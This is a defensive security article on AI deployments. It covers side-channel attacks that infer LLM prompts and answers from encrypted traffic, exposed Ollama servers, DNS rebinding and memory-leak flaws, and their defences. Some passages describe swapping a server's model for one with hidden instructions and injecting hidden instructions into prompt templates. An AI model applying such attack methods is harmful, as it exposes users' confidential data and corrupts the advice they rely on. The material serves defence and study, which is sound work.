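An honest company can still lose control of its gateway, as the LiteLLM compromises showed. The law firm can avoid an outside operator by running its own gateway, but it must then update the software and protect the provider keys itself.

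### Defences on the connection

Developers should leave the standard certificate checks on and test their apps with false certificates, as Yang and colleagues did. An app can go further with certificate pinning, accepting only particular certificates or keys for its server. This also blocks a company's inspection proxy, so the IT department has to exempt the app from inspection or stop staff from using it. Pinning can break the app if the provider changes its certificate unexpectedly.

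Neither measure helps if the client has the wrong address. A firm can set the address centrally, where the tool allows this, so that a project file can't override it. It can also set its firewall to let the tool connect only to the provider. Developers should read the settings files in a downloaded project before opening it with an agent.

The DPoP tokens described earlier would make a redirected request much less useful to an attacker, because a statement signed for their server wouldn't work at the real one.

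Connecting directly to the provider is the simplest defence against a bad gateway, but the firm then has to manage a separate account with each provider and loses automatic switching when one is down. If it keeps the gateway, it should require a person to approve risky commands, run agents in a sandbox and keep passwords out of the text that agents read. Logging each request and answer helps an investigator work out what data was exposed to the gateway, but it won't stop an attack. Liu and colleagues' log used only about 1.26 kilobytes per entry.

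Response signing would let a client detect changes to a response that passes through a gateway. The provider would sign the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the client's request, and the client would check the signature before acting. The random number would prevent a gateway from reusing an old signed response. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that offered response signing in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues couldn't use it through the ordinary services they tested later that year.

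Signing would not stop a gateway from copying the contract or a password in the prompt, because the gateway reads them before the provider receives them. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues propose running the part of the gateway that handles readable text inside sealed hardware that the operator can't inspect.

### The shorter path in local inference

When the client and the model run on the same laptop, the prompt doesn't cross a network, so nobody can intercept it on the Wi-Fi or read it at an outside gateway.

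A client can still connect to the wrong server. Many chat programs and coding agents can use either a local model or a remote one, depending on a single setting. If someone changes that setting, the program may send a lawyer's contract to a stranger's server while the lawyer believes it never leaves the laptop. A firewall rule that blocks the client from the internet prevents this, but an agent that needs the web can't work with it.

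Traffic to a model on the office server travels a short network path that the firm controls. It still needs TLS, because a visitor on the Wi-Fi or an infected printer may be able to intercept it. The firm can create its own certificate for the server, but laptops will reject it until the IT department adds the firm's certificate authority to their trusted lists. Switching off certificate checking would also stop the rejections, but it would let anyone on the network pose as the server.

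Remote access to a local model can expose readable traffic to another company. Suppose a lawyer wants to send a contract to the office model from home, and a colleague publishes the model through ngrok, a service that makes a local program available at an internet address. For web connections, ngrok by default decrypts the traffic on its servers before forwarding it over another encrypted connection. The model still runs in the office, but ngrok handles the contract in readable form. The firm can avoid this by using ngrok's end-to-end encryption or a VPN that ends at its own office.

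## What encrypted traffic reveals

Even when TLS works perfectly and the client has reached the right server, a stranger on the café Wi-Fi can learn something about the lawyer's question from the sizes and timing of the packets, which TLS leaves visible. AI services are unusually exposed to this side channel because of how they send their answers.

### From words to record sizes

Most services stream the answer, sending each text token, or a small group, as soon as it is ready. TLS puts each piece in an encrypted record, whose size McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express as an equation:

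size of encrypted record = size of contents + constant

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, use the sentence "I have an itchy rash" to show how a model splits text. It makes five text tokens, and the space before a word belongs to that word's token. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, measured a constant of 102 bytes per packet on DeepSeek's chatbot, so the sentence would produce these sizes there:

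| Text token | Characters | Encrypted size |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 1 | 103 bytes |
| " have" | 5 | 107 bytes |
| " an" | 3 | 105 bytes |
| " itchy" | 6 | 108 bytes |
| " rash" | 5 | 107 bytes |

An observer who subtracts 102 from each size gets the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token. The sizes would then be 103, 108, 111, 117 and 122 bytes, and the differences between them give the same lengths. If the service sent the whole sentence at once, the observer would see a single record of 122 bytes and learn only that the text has 20 characters.

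Many sentences share the same sequence of word lengths. Weiss and colleagues count 880 English nouns of four letters and 905 of five, so "She has a ____ and a ____" has nearly 800,000 possible completions. But most would be odd in context, and a language model is good at picking out the likely ones.

### The 2024 attack on ChatGPT and Copilot

Weiss and colleagues retrained two small language models to translate sequences of token lengths into English. One reconstructed the first sentence of an answer, and the other reconstructed each later sentence, using the guess at the previous sentence as context. They trained both on GPT-4 answers because AI assistants reuse stock phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for".

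"What Was Your Prompt? A Remote Keylogging Attack on AI Assistants" describes an attack that infers the text of AI answers from encrypted traffic. In a test on 10,000 answers, it accurately reconstructed 29% of first sentences and inferred the topic of 55%. For whole answers, it accurately reconstructed about 5% and inferred the topic of 38%. The test for topics was lenient. One answer said that certain foods help with "mental focus and productivity", and the attack's output counted as a success although it had "weight loss and inflammation" instead.

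Real traffic was harder to read. The success rate on first sentences ranged from 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent text tokens in pairs, to 53% for the custom chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace.

The researchers had warned the companies, and Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* was one response. Cloudflare added a string of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. OpenAI's API later began to vary the number of text tokens it sent at a time instead of always sending two. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was a simple countermeasure. These changes broke the assumptions of the 2024 attack, but newer attacks can work with less detail.

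### Whisper Leak

A government looking for people who discuss a banned subject doesn't need their exact words. McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, among ordinary conversations.

The researchers wrote 100 phrasings of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, each sent once. They added random spaces to make every request different, so that stored results from earlier requests wouldn't affect the timing. They recorded the size and arrival time of each encrypted record, and kept back 20 of the 100 phrasings to test whether the attack worked on new wording.

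The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences; and a version of the small language model BERT that takes sizes and timings as input instead of words. Each classifier scores each conversation, and the observer flags those that score above a chosen threshold.

Recall is the share of target conversations that the observer flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target. If there are 20 target conversations and the observer flags 10, 8 of them correctly, recall is 40% and precision is 80%. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% here because roughly half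 of the test conversations were about the target.

McDonald and Bar Or report an AUPRC above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their results show 13 at 98.0% or higher and 17 above 97%. For most models, the attack needed only record sizes. It did less well against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (91%), Google's Gemini models (82–84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71–78%).

### One target in 10,000 conversations

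Almost no real conversations are about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation for every 10,000 unrelated ones. They project 100% precision at 5–20% recall for 17 models, and at 50% recall for eight of those. Microsoft describes this precision as "no false alarms".

Whether that is realistic depends on the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose an observer monitors 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are about the target, and has 10% recall. The observer correctly flags 100 conversations, along with these false alarms:

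| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 780 | about 12,800 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 2,343 | about 4,270 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 91% |

The sample is far too small to establish the rates in the last two rows. The published projections are consistent with a test on about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716. One false alarm in a test of that size gives a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall and 2.3% at 10% recall, and both numbers appear several times in the results. If the test was that size, a projection of 100% would mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in 2,343 conversations.

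That result would be nearly certain if the true false-alarm rate were one in 100,000, but it would also occur almost a third of the time if the rate were one in 2,000. With 95% confidence, the data rule out only rates above about one in 780. At that rate, precision would be under 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm, and showing that it is at most one in a million would take about 3 million.

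Microsoft cautions that the precision figures are projections, limited by the volume and variety of the data. Variety may matter as much as volume, because most of the Quora questions had nothing to do with crime or finance. Real traffic includes questions about tax evasion and banking rules, which might look much more like the target.

A government could still use the attack as a first filter before closer surveillance, because a precision of 2.3% is 230 times better than picking conversations at random. The observer could also watch the same person for longer or collect more training data. When McDonald and Bar Or expanded the data for GPT-4o to 121,111 conversations, all three classifiers improved.

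### Timing, and rebuilding the prompt

Timing reveals more when a service uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Correct guesses are sent together, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstracts of two papers on attacks that use such patterns. Carlini and Nasr could tell a conversation about medical advice from one about coding with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), an observer tries to identify which of 50 known prompts a user has sent. Accuracy was 78–100% across four forms of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. When the model's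 answers varied more, the lowest accuracy fell to 24%.

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) inferred private attributes of users in medical and financial applications. They were right 71–92% of the time on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, and 50–90% of the time on ChatGPT.

In the most ambitious attack, NetEcho, Zhang and colleagues try to rebuild both the prompt and the answer. The attacker first sends thousands of questions to the same service and records the traffic. For each victim, the attacker finds the recorded conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's and has a language model write an answer that fits the sizes observed in the victim's traffic. Another model guesses the prompt, and the attacker sends that guess to the service to see whether it produces similar traffic. Rebuilding 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in fees and took about 150 hours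 of computing on the researchers' own graphics processors.

Zhang and colleagues report a 95% success rate, but they count a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts followed a template, so the closest recorded prompts were already 60–94% similar, depending on the measure, before any reconstruction. The tests on legal clauses are a better measure of what the traffic adds. For DeepSeek's chatbot, character-level similarity rose from 42% to 90% for the answers, but only from 31% to 45% for the prompts. An attacker could probably work out what kind of clause a lawyer had asked about, but not its exact wording.

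### The September 2026 benchmark

Attacks like these are hard to compare because each research group records its own traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a shared dataset of 60,000 interactions, in which ten models each answered 60 prompts 100 times. The prompts fall into six categories, including summarisation, code generation and logical reasoning.

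The classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Bursts of consecutive records in the same direction alone gave 94.2% accuracy. The model's name may not be very sensitive, but attacks such as NetEcho require the attacker to know it.

To identify prompt categories, the researchers trained the classifier on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12. It identified the right category 67.4% of the time from the traffic of the answers alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It most often confused code with mathematics, since both tend to produce long, multi-step answers. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 97.7% for models and 76.7% for categories.

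Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to disguise the model by rewording the prompts, adding instructions before and after the original text. Identification fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. These tests measure how well a classifier trained on one set-up works on another. An attacker who expected rewording could train on reworded prompts and might recover some of the loss. The tests don't show whether rewording hides the category of the prompt, which matters more to the lawyer.

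A second dataset covers teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis. An observer who saw all the traffic between the agents and the model identified the task about 85% of the time. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic identified it 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

The researchers downloaded the models and ran them on their own server, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. They didn't test padding, and the classifier chose only among options it had been trained on. An observer of a commercial service would face a harder task. The results apply more directly to a firm that runs its own server without extra protection.

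### Padding, grouping and dummy packets

Starting in June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or told the 28 providers about their attack, and they published it that November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had added protections. Some other providers declined, and several never answered.

OpenAI protects answers by padding each piece with a string of random length. The developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* says the padding is on by default and adds a small amount of data. Developers can switch it off if they trust the network between their program and OpenAI.

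A service can also group several text tokens before sending them, or insert dummy packets that contain no text. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three defences on GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and resisted the defences:

| Defence | Cost | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | slightly more data | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five text tokens | text appears in jumps | 98.2% | 94.8% |
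| Dummy packets | two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding doesn't hide timing, and its effect partly averages out over a long answer. McDonald and Bar Or still think random padding probably makes current attacks impractical. This is plausible because a small loss of accuracy can produce many more false alarms when targets are rare, but they didn't measure the false-positive rate at that scale.

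Constant padding is stronger, but it sends more data because the service has to pad every piece to the longest possible length. If the service made every piece in the earlier example 16 characters long, all five records would be 118 bytes and their sizes would reveal nothing about the words. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, the attack did no better than guessing against constant padding.

Even constant padding leaves the timing and number of records visible, and how much these reveal depends on the service. Zhang and colleagues simulated padding that left an attacker with only the information from bursts. With ten possible topics, the attacker could still identify the topic of 73% of medical conversations on DeepSeek's chatbot, down from 98%. On a chatbot built on GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 92% to 11%, about as good as guessing.

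Sending text tokens in groups hides their individual lengths and leaves fewer timings to observe. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but results from real services are less encouraging. The attack still had an AUPRC of 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 text tokens at a time, and 83.5% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. At 50 text tokens a second, a group of 55 makes the reader wait just over a second between groups.

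The safest form of grouping is to send the whole answer at once. The observer then sees only its total length and how long it took. The lawyer has to wait for the complete answer, which could take a minute for a long contract review, but the delay doesn't matter for an automated tool that processes contracts overnight.

Dummy packets let the real text arrive without delay, but they have to be numerous and realistic. Zhang and colleagues inserted copies of real packets at random points. Adding up to 20% more packets lowered the attack's accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. With one dummy for every real packet, accuracy on legal topics fell to 12% for DeepSeek's API and 39% for the GPT-based chatbot. McDonald and Bar Or tested a version of this defense that made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

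Microsoft also suggests that users connect through a VPN on untrusted networks. The VPN hides from the café which AI service the lawyer is using, but its operator and anyone watching the traffic beyond it can still see the original sizes and timings.

### Whether some leakage is unavoidable

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proves that under certain conditions an observer can always learn something. The theorem covers encrypted traffic in general, but the argument is easy to follow using an example with two conversation topics.

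Suppose some feature of the traffic, such as the average record size, differs by Δ between the two topics before the service sends anything. Padding, delays and network noise then alter the traffic by an average of at most C. Each unit of alteration changes the feature by at most L, so each topic's average moves by at most LC. In the worst case the two averages move towards each other, which leaves a gap of Δ − 2LC. The observer's equipment preserves a fraction ρ of that gap. If the topics are equally likely, the information that leaks is at least

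(1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)² bits

In the paper's example, with Δ = 1, LC = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the best classifier is right at least 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula guarantees a leak of at least about 0.04 bits, a small fraction of the one bit needed to know the topic for certain. But if the observer sees many independent conversations on the same topic, the chance of a wrong conclusion shrinks exponentially with the number of conversations.

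The proof assumes that C is less than Δ/2L, meaning that the defence is too weak to close the gap. Liu, Cheng and Liu justify this by arguing that real systems put efficiency first, and that making all applications look alike would ruin them. This argument is convincing for their main comparison, between video streaming and web browsing, but weaker for two conversations with the same chatbot, because text takes up so little data.

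For example, a service could send ten records of 1,000 bytes every second for one minute, whatever the answer. Each answer would use 600 kilobytes, less than many phone photos. An observer would learn that the lawyer had asked something, and perhaps that a very long answer had needed a second minute. But short answers would use as much data as long ones, and a billion answers a day would add up to 600 terabytes. A provider could therefore remove nearly all of this leakage, but only by sending extra data with every answer.

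A defence that hides only one feature of the traffic will probably still leak information through the others. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), by the same three researchers, divides the total leakage into three parts: what the sizes reveal, what the directions add once the sizes are known, and what the timings add after that. In a test on visits to 95 websites through Tor, an anonymity network that sends data in fixed-size cells, the sizes revealed almost nothing, but the directions still leaked 0.637 bits.

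### Which deployments leak

Running the model on the lawyer's own laptop is the most complete defence against these attacks, because a network observer then has no inference traffic to measure. An agent that looks things up online is still exposed, because its web requests cross the network.

An office server running a model sends the same kind of stream as a cloud service, but only someone on the office network can observe it. If a lawyer connects to that server from home, or the firm rents a server in a data centre, the stream crosses the internet. It may be less protected than a cloud provider's stream, because standard inference software doesn't usually pad it.

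Zhang and colleagues compared seven kinds of deployment. Only one had full protection, the providers' own chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which group the text and pad it into packets of several thousand bytes. For the other six, the researchers trained a classifier to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics:

| Deployment | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98% | 93% |
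| DeepSeek's API | 94% | 89% |
| OpenAI's API (GPT-4o) | 73% | 81% |
| Chatbot built on OpenAI's API | 92% | 89% |
| Chatbot on a self-hosted vLLM server with padding | 92% | 90% |
| API of a self-hosted vLLM server | 87% | 86% |

The figures for OpenAI's API probably predate OpenAI's introduction of padding in August 2025, since Zhang and colleagues knew of no API provider except Cloudflare that used padding.

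In the two chatbots in the middle of the table, the model server groups or pads its output, but the web application that receives it then sends the text to the user's browser one token at a time, without padding. A firm could easily miss this weakness. If the law firm's contract-review tool works like this, OpenAI's padding protects the connection between OpenAI and the firm's server but not the one between that server and a lawyer in a café. A gateway that strips the padding before forwarding an answer would cause the same problem.

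Zhang and colleagues explain that few applications add their own padding because it means changing a standard message format, which can break other software. A firm that controls both the server and the client runs less risk of this. It can turn off streaming for remote users, or send the text in larger groups padded to a fixed size. Neither measure stops timing attacks through shared caches, which come from other users of the server, not from observers on the network.

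## How a local AI server becomes reachable from the internet

An observer in the café can only measure the traffic between a lawyer and the firm's own server, but a stranger who can connect to that server can run prompts on it, change its models and, if a flaw in the software allows it, read the lawyers' prompts from its memory. Thousands of owners have opened their servers to strangers, and many probably don't know it.

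### From one computer to the whole internet

Suppose the law firm's developer installs Ollama on an office computer. Ollama runs as a server that waits for requests at an address and a port. The port is a number that tells the computer which program a connection is for. Ollama's *FAQ* gives the default as address 127.0.0.1, port 11434. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 to mean itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect.

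A colleague wants to use the model too, so the developer changes the address to 0.0.0.0. Ollama then accepts requests through every network connection on the computer, including wired, Wi-Fi and any VPN. The colleague can now connect, but so can a visitor on the same Wi-Fi.

A router usually drops connections that start outside the local network, because it has no rule for which machine should receive them. If the developer adds a port-forwarding rule to use the model from home, the router sends connections from anyone on the internet to the office computer. A rented server often has its own public address and no router in front of it, so changing the listening address to 0.0.0.0 exposes it immediately unless a firewall blocks the port.

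A tunnel such as ngrok gets past the router without changing these settings, because it starts with an outgoing connection from the office computer. Ollama's FAQ has short recipes for ngrok, Cloudflare's tunnel and the web server Nginx, and none includes a login. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) warns about tunnels that somebody opened for a demonstration and never closed. Such tunnels are easy to miss because Ollama still listens only on 127.0.0.1.

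A less obvious exposure comes from Docker, which runs a program in a container with its own private network. The owner must "publish" a port before anyone outside the machine can reach the program. The command in Ollama's installation instructions publishes port 11434 without specifying an address. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that this opens the port on all of the machine's addresses, and calls publishing "insecure by default". Writing 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number limits access to the machine itself, although in Docker releases before 28.0.0 other machines on the same local network could still reach the port.

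The machine's firewall may not protect a server that runs in a Docker container. According to Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls*, Docker diverts a container's traffic before it reaches the rules of ufw, the firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu. The developer can therefore block port 11434 in ufw and still leave the server reachable from the internet.

The container version may also explain why *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, describes Ollama as listening on all network connections by default. For an ordinary installation, that description contradicts the FAQ.

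### The missing password

Ollama's documentation states that the local interface requires no authentication, so anyone who can connect to an open port can use it.

The same interface also lets strangers download models, delete them and create new ones with any standing instructions, according to insecurestack in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, who confirmed on a private test server that deletion needs no credentials. An attacker could replace the law firm's model with one of the same name that has hidden instructions to approve every indemnity clause, and the lawyers would notice only that the advice had become worse.

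Users have asked Ollama to add a login since October 2023. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, published by LeakIX, a service that searches the internet for exposed systems, lists these requests, along with working code that Ollama's founder turned down in 2024. Ollama says that owners need different kinds of login, so they should put a separate proxy server in front of Ollama. This is reasonable for a large company that already has a login system, and someone using a model on one laptop needs no password.

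LeakIX replies that most people will never set up a proxy, and compares Ollama with databases that once had equally open defaults. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB later changed its defaults. Redis, another database, now refuses outside connections unless the owner explicitly allows them. A similar rule in Ollama wouldn't inconvenience laptop users. The number of exposed servers supports LeakIX's argument, but it doesn't show what share of owners forget the proxy, because the count leaves out well-protected servers.

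### Reaching a local-only server through the browser

A server on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections from any program on the computer, including the browser, which runs code from every website the user visits. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's responses. But they distinguish sites by name, and the owner of a name decides which numerical address the domain name system (DNS) returns for it.

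DNS rebinding can let a website read responses from an AI server running on a visitor's computer. For example, a lawyer running Ollama locally opens a page on an attacker's site, and DNS gives the address of the attacker's server. The attacker then changes the DNS record to 127.0.0.1. When the page next sends a request to its own site, the browser delivers it to Ollama on the lawyer's computer. The site's name hasn't changed, so the browser lets the page read the response.

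Doussot (2024) showed in *Technical Advisory* that this attack worked against Ollama and could take as little as three seconds. The page could chat with the models, delete them, or copy files that Ollama had permission to read. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-28224 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ollama's developers wrote a fix the day they received the report and released it six days later, on 14 March 2024, in version 0.1.29.

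Doussot recommended that a server for local use reject any request that names something other than the local machine. This works because every web request includes the name of the site it is meant for, and after rebinding that name is still the attacker's.

This defence is harder to apply when other machines also use the server, because they may legitimately reach it by other names. In August 2026 the problem returned in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that NemoClaw's Windows set-up left Ollama open to rebinding. Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, explains that Ollama's checks failed because it was listening beyond 127.0.0.1. A malicious page could rewrite the template that Ollama wraps around every prompt, adding instructions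 that were hidden from the agent software and affected all later conversations. Listening on 0.0.0.0 can be dangerous even behind a router that blocks every outside connection.

### How many servers are exposed

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from about 1,000 to about 300,000. Cisco reported the lowest count, using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, covers the longest period. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the most recent count, from a scan by the security company Rapid7.

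| Source | Date | Open servers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Shodan search, then a test question |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | 175,108 | all servers seen over 293 days |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | its own continuous scan |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | over 25,000 | Shodan search |
| Cyera | May 2026 | about 300,000 | no method given |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 4 July 2026 | 32,723 | Shodan search |
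| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | scan that also read the lists of models |

SentinelLABS's total is large mainly because it adds up nearly ten months of scans. Of the servers counted, 36% appeared only once. Some of these were probably the same machines under new addresses, since many home connections change address periodically. A scanner that identifies servers by address could count a server whose address changes weekly as 42 servers over 293 days. A core of about 23,000 servers, close to the Shodan count from April, produced most of the sightings.

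Cisco's figure is almost certainly too low. insecurestack describes the April search as the same one Cisco used and reports 22 times as many servers, but acknowledges that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama. Cisco's tool also found over 1,000 of its 1,139 servers in the first ten minutes, so it may have run out of search results before finding all the exposed servers. SentinelLABS was already observing its much larger core of servers during 2025. Most of the apparent 22-fold growth therefore probably comes from better counting.

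Cyera's figure of 300,000 is hard to accept without knowing how it was counted, since it is well above even the total for 293 days. The Rapid7 count could be low because of a stricter definition, blocked scans or a real decline. The scans' results also differ on where the servers are. Rapid7 found the most in Germany, with 17%, while Cisco found 37% in the United States and 9% in Germany. A fair estimate for any one day in mid-2026 is a few tens of thousands of servers.

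Not every open server was running a model when researchers checked. Cisco got answers from live models on 214 of the servers it found (19%), and insecurestack found a model in memory on 8–12% of a sample of 254 in the EU. But Ollama removes a model from memory after five minutes without requests, so a server with no model in memory may still be in daily use.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found 1,221 open servers running llama.cpp, an inference program that many local tools build on. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI services of several kinds. Only 2% had a login at the level of the web connection, though some of the others may have had their own login page.

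A large share of these servers are local only in the sense that the user controls the software. In LeakIX's data, the networks of four companies that rent out servers (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo) host 4,097 of the 12,269 servers, or a third. SentinelLABS puts 32% on the largest cloud companies' networks and another 32% on home and telecom networks. A different classification of the same servers puts 56% on telecom networks, and up to 19% could not be classified. LeakIX's remark that "these aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" therefore applies to only some of the servers.

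### What strangers do with an open server

Researchers study attackers by running decoy servers that appear to belong to careless owners and record every request. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that decoys run by their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Automated scanners found the servers first. Typically two to eight hours later, machines linked to the silver.inc marketplace tested which models the servers offered and how well those models answered, so that access could be resold.

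By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a search for MCP servers, which Cohen and Fogel consider a separate campaign. MCP servers can be worth more to an attacker than a model because they may connect to a company's files and databases. The overview of the campaign doesn't give the number of decoys or define a session, so the 35,000 sessions are evidence of steady interest but can't be used to estimate how often an owner should expect an attack.

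Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a single decoy in more detail. In an experiment documented in April 2026, an investigator set up a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer, to look like a powerful AI server. It appeared to run several popular inference tools and a coding model with its safety training removed, and it offered an MCP tool called "get_credentials". Its replies actually came from a small program that picked the closest match to each question from 500 stored answers.

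Shodan listed the decoy within three hours, and the first probing requests arrived an hour later. Over the next month the decoy received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of which were attempts to find AI systems. In the last week there were 175 attempts to use the model. Strangers asked it to analyse a microprocessor's documentation, to sort social media posts about new vulnerabilities and to write an erotic novel. One tried to use it as a relay to Anthropic's models.

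None of the visitors tried to run their own code or take over the machine. Kaspersky finds this surprising and suspects the logs have gaps. The decoy was also unusually tempting, and its stored answers may have put off some attackers. By the third week, one scanning tool had started sending abstract questions to detect servers that return stored answers.

A larger experiment suggests that most visitors gather information about a server without using its models. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 14 decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only listed the models, checked the version or gathered similar information. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, asked a model to write anything.

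Rapid7 looked for signs of outside access on real servers. According to Cornelißen, 4,209 of the 7,675 (55%) had such signs in their lists of models. The lists on 3,091 servers had entries with odd names such as "zzvitals-beacon", sometimes including the server's own address, and 1,817 servers had models loaded from a bare numerical address. Such an entry shows that a stranger changed the server, but not that they read anything. A stranger who only runs prompts adds nothing to the list, so strangers may have used the other 45% too.

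Some attackers use the stolen computing power for further attacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec discovered an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

The risk to the owner's data depends on what else is exposed. SentinelLABS found that 48% of servers advertised tool calling, and it considers servers that can act on other systems the most serious risk. But in Ollama, this label only means that the model can generate a tool call, which another program has to carry out, so the 48% doesn't show how many servers could reach files. If the law firm exposes only Ollama, strangers can use its model, but exposing the contract-review tool that searches the firm's documents would let them ask for the contracts in plain English.

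### Bleeding Llama

A flaw in the inference software can expose the owner's data even if no other program is open. The clearest example is CVE-2026-7482, which Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026 and named Bleeding Llama. The flaw was in the Ollama code that converts an uploaded model file to a smaller format. The code didn't check the size stated in the file against the data it contained, so if the stated size was too large, Ollama copied neighbouring memory too. A stranger could then retrieve the copy without a password.

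That memory could contain users' prompts, chat histories, standing instructions and the program's settings, which often include API keys. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts can stay in an inference program's memory long after it has answered them, so the stranger didn't have to attack while a lawyer was typing. If the law firm had used the server to review contracts and kept a key for a cloud model in its settings, the contracts and the key could have leaked. Coding agents that used the server also left the contents of files in its memory.

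Ollama had fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 on 25 February, more than two months before the disclosure. According to NewMaxx, the release notes didn't describe it as a security fix, so owners had no particular reason to update quickly. Security scanners rely on CVE numbers to warn about old versions, and the flaw didn't receive one until 28 April.

The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw probably affected over 300,000 servers. That figure is Cyera's estimate of all exposed servers, including any already patched, so fewer were at risk. NewMaxx notes that Cyera had not confirmed any real attacks, but the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in the server's log, so most victims would not have noticed.

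Some owners are slow to update their servers. In May 2024, Ollama fixed CVE-2024-37032, a flaw that could let a stranger take control of an Ollama server. In February 2026, 21 months later, LeakIX found roughly 1,000 exposed servers (8%) still running vulnerable versions.

Ollama's update process is part of the reason. On Macs and Windows, Ollama downloads new versions automatically, but the user has to restart it to apply them. On Linux, which most rented servers use, the owner has to run the installation script again to update.

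The Windows updater also never checked that an update came from Ollama. An attacker who could tamper with the response to an update check could install a program that ran at every login. NewMaxx found no published fix as of 10 May and advised Windows users to turn off automatic downloads. Users who did so had to install the fix for Bleeding Llama by hand.

Other inference servers have had comparable flaws. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one from 2025 in vLLM that could let a malicious request run code on the server. A 2026 flaw in SGLang allowed a malicious model file to do the same once the owner loaded it. Another 2026 flaw, in llama.cpp, bypassed an earlier fix to the code that reads model files.

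Ibrahim and colleagues tested that llama.cpp code with over 12 million automatically altered inputs in 24 hours. No input caused a crash, and no damaged file loaded. This is encouraging, but a day of testing covers only some of the possible files. The test also didn't cover Ollama's own conversion code, which contained Bleeding Llama.

### Closing the server

The simplest protection is to keep the server on 127.0.0.1 and, with Docker, to publish the port only on that address. Other computers on the network then can't connect directly, even if their users have a legitimate need for the model. Programs on the same computer, such as a code editor's plug-in, can still connect, and so could a web page if a DNS rebinding flaw reappeared.

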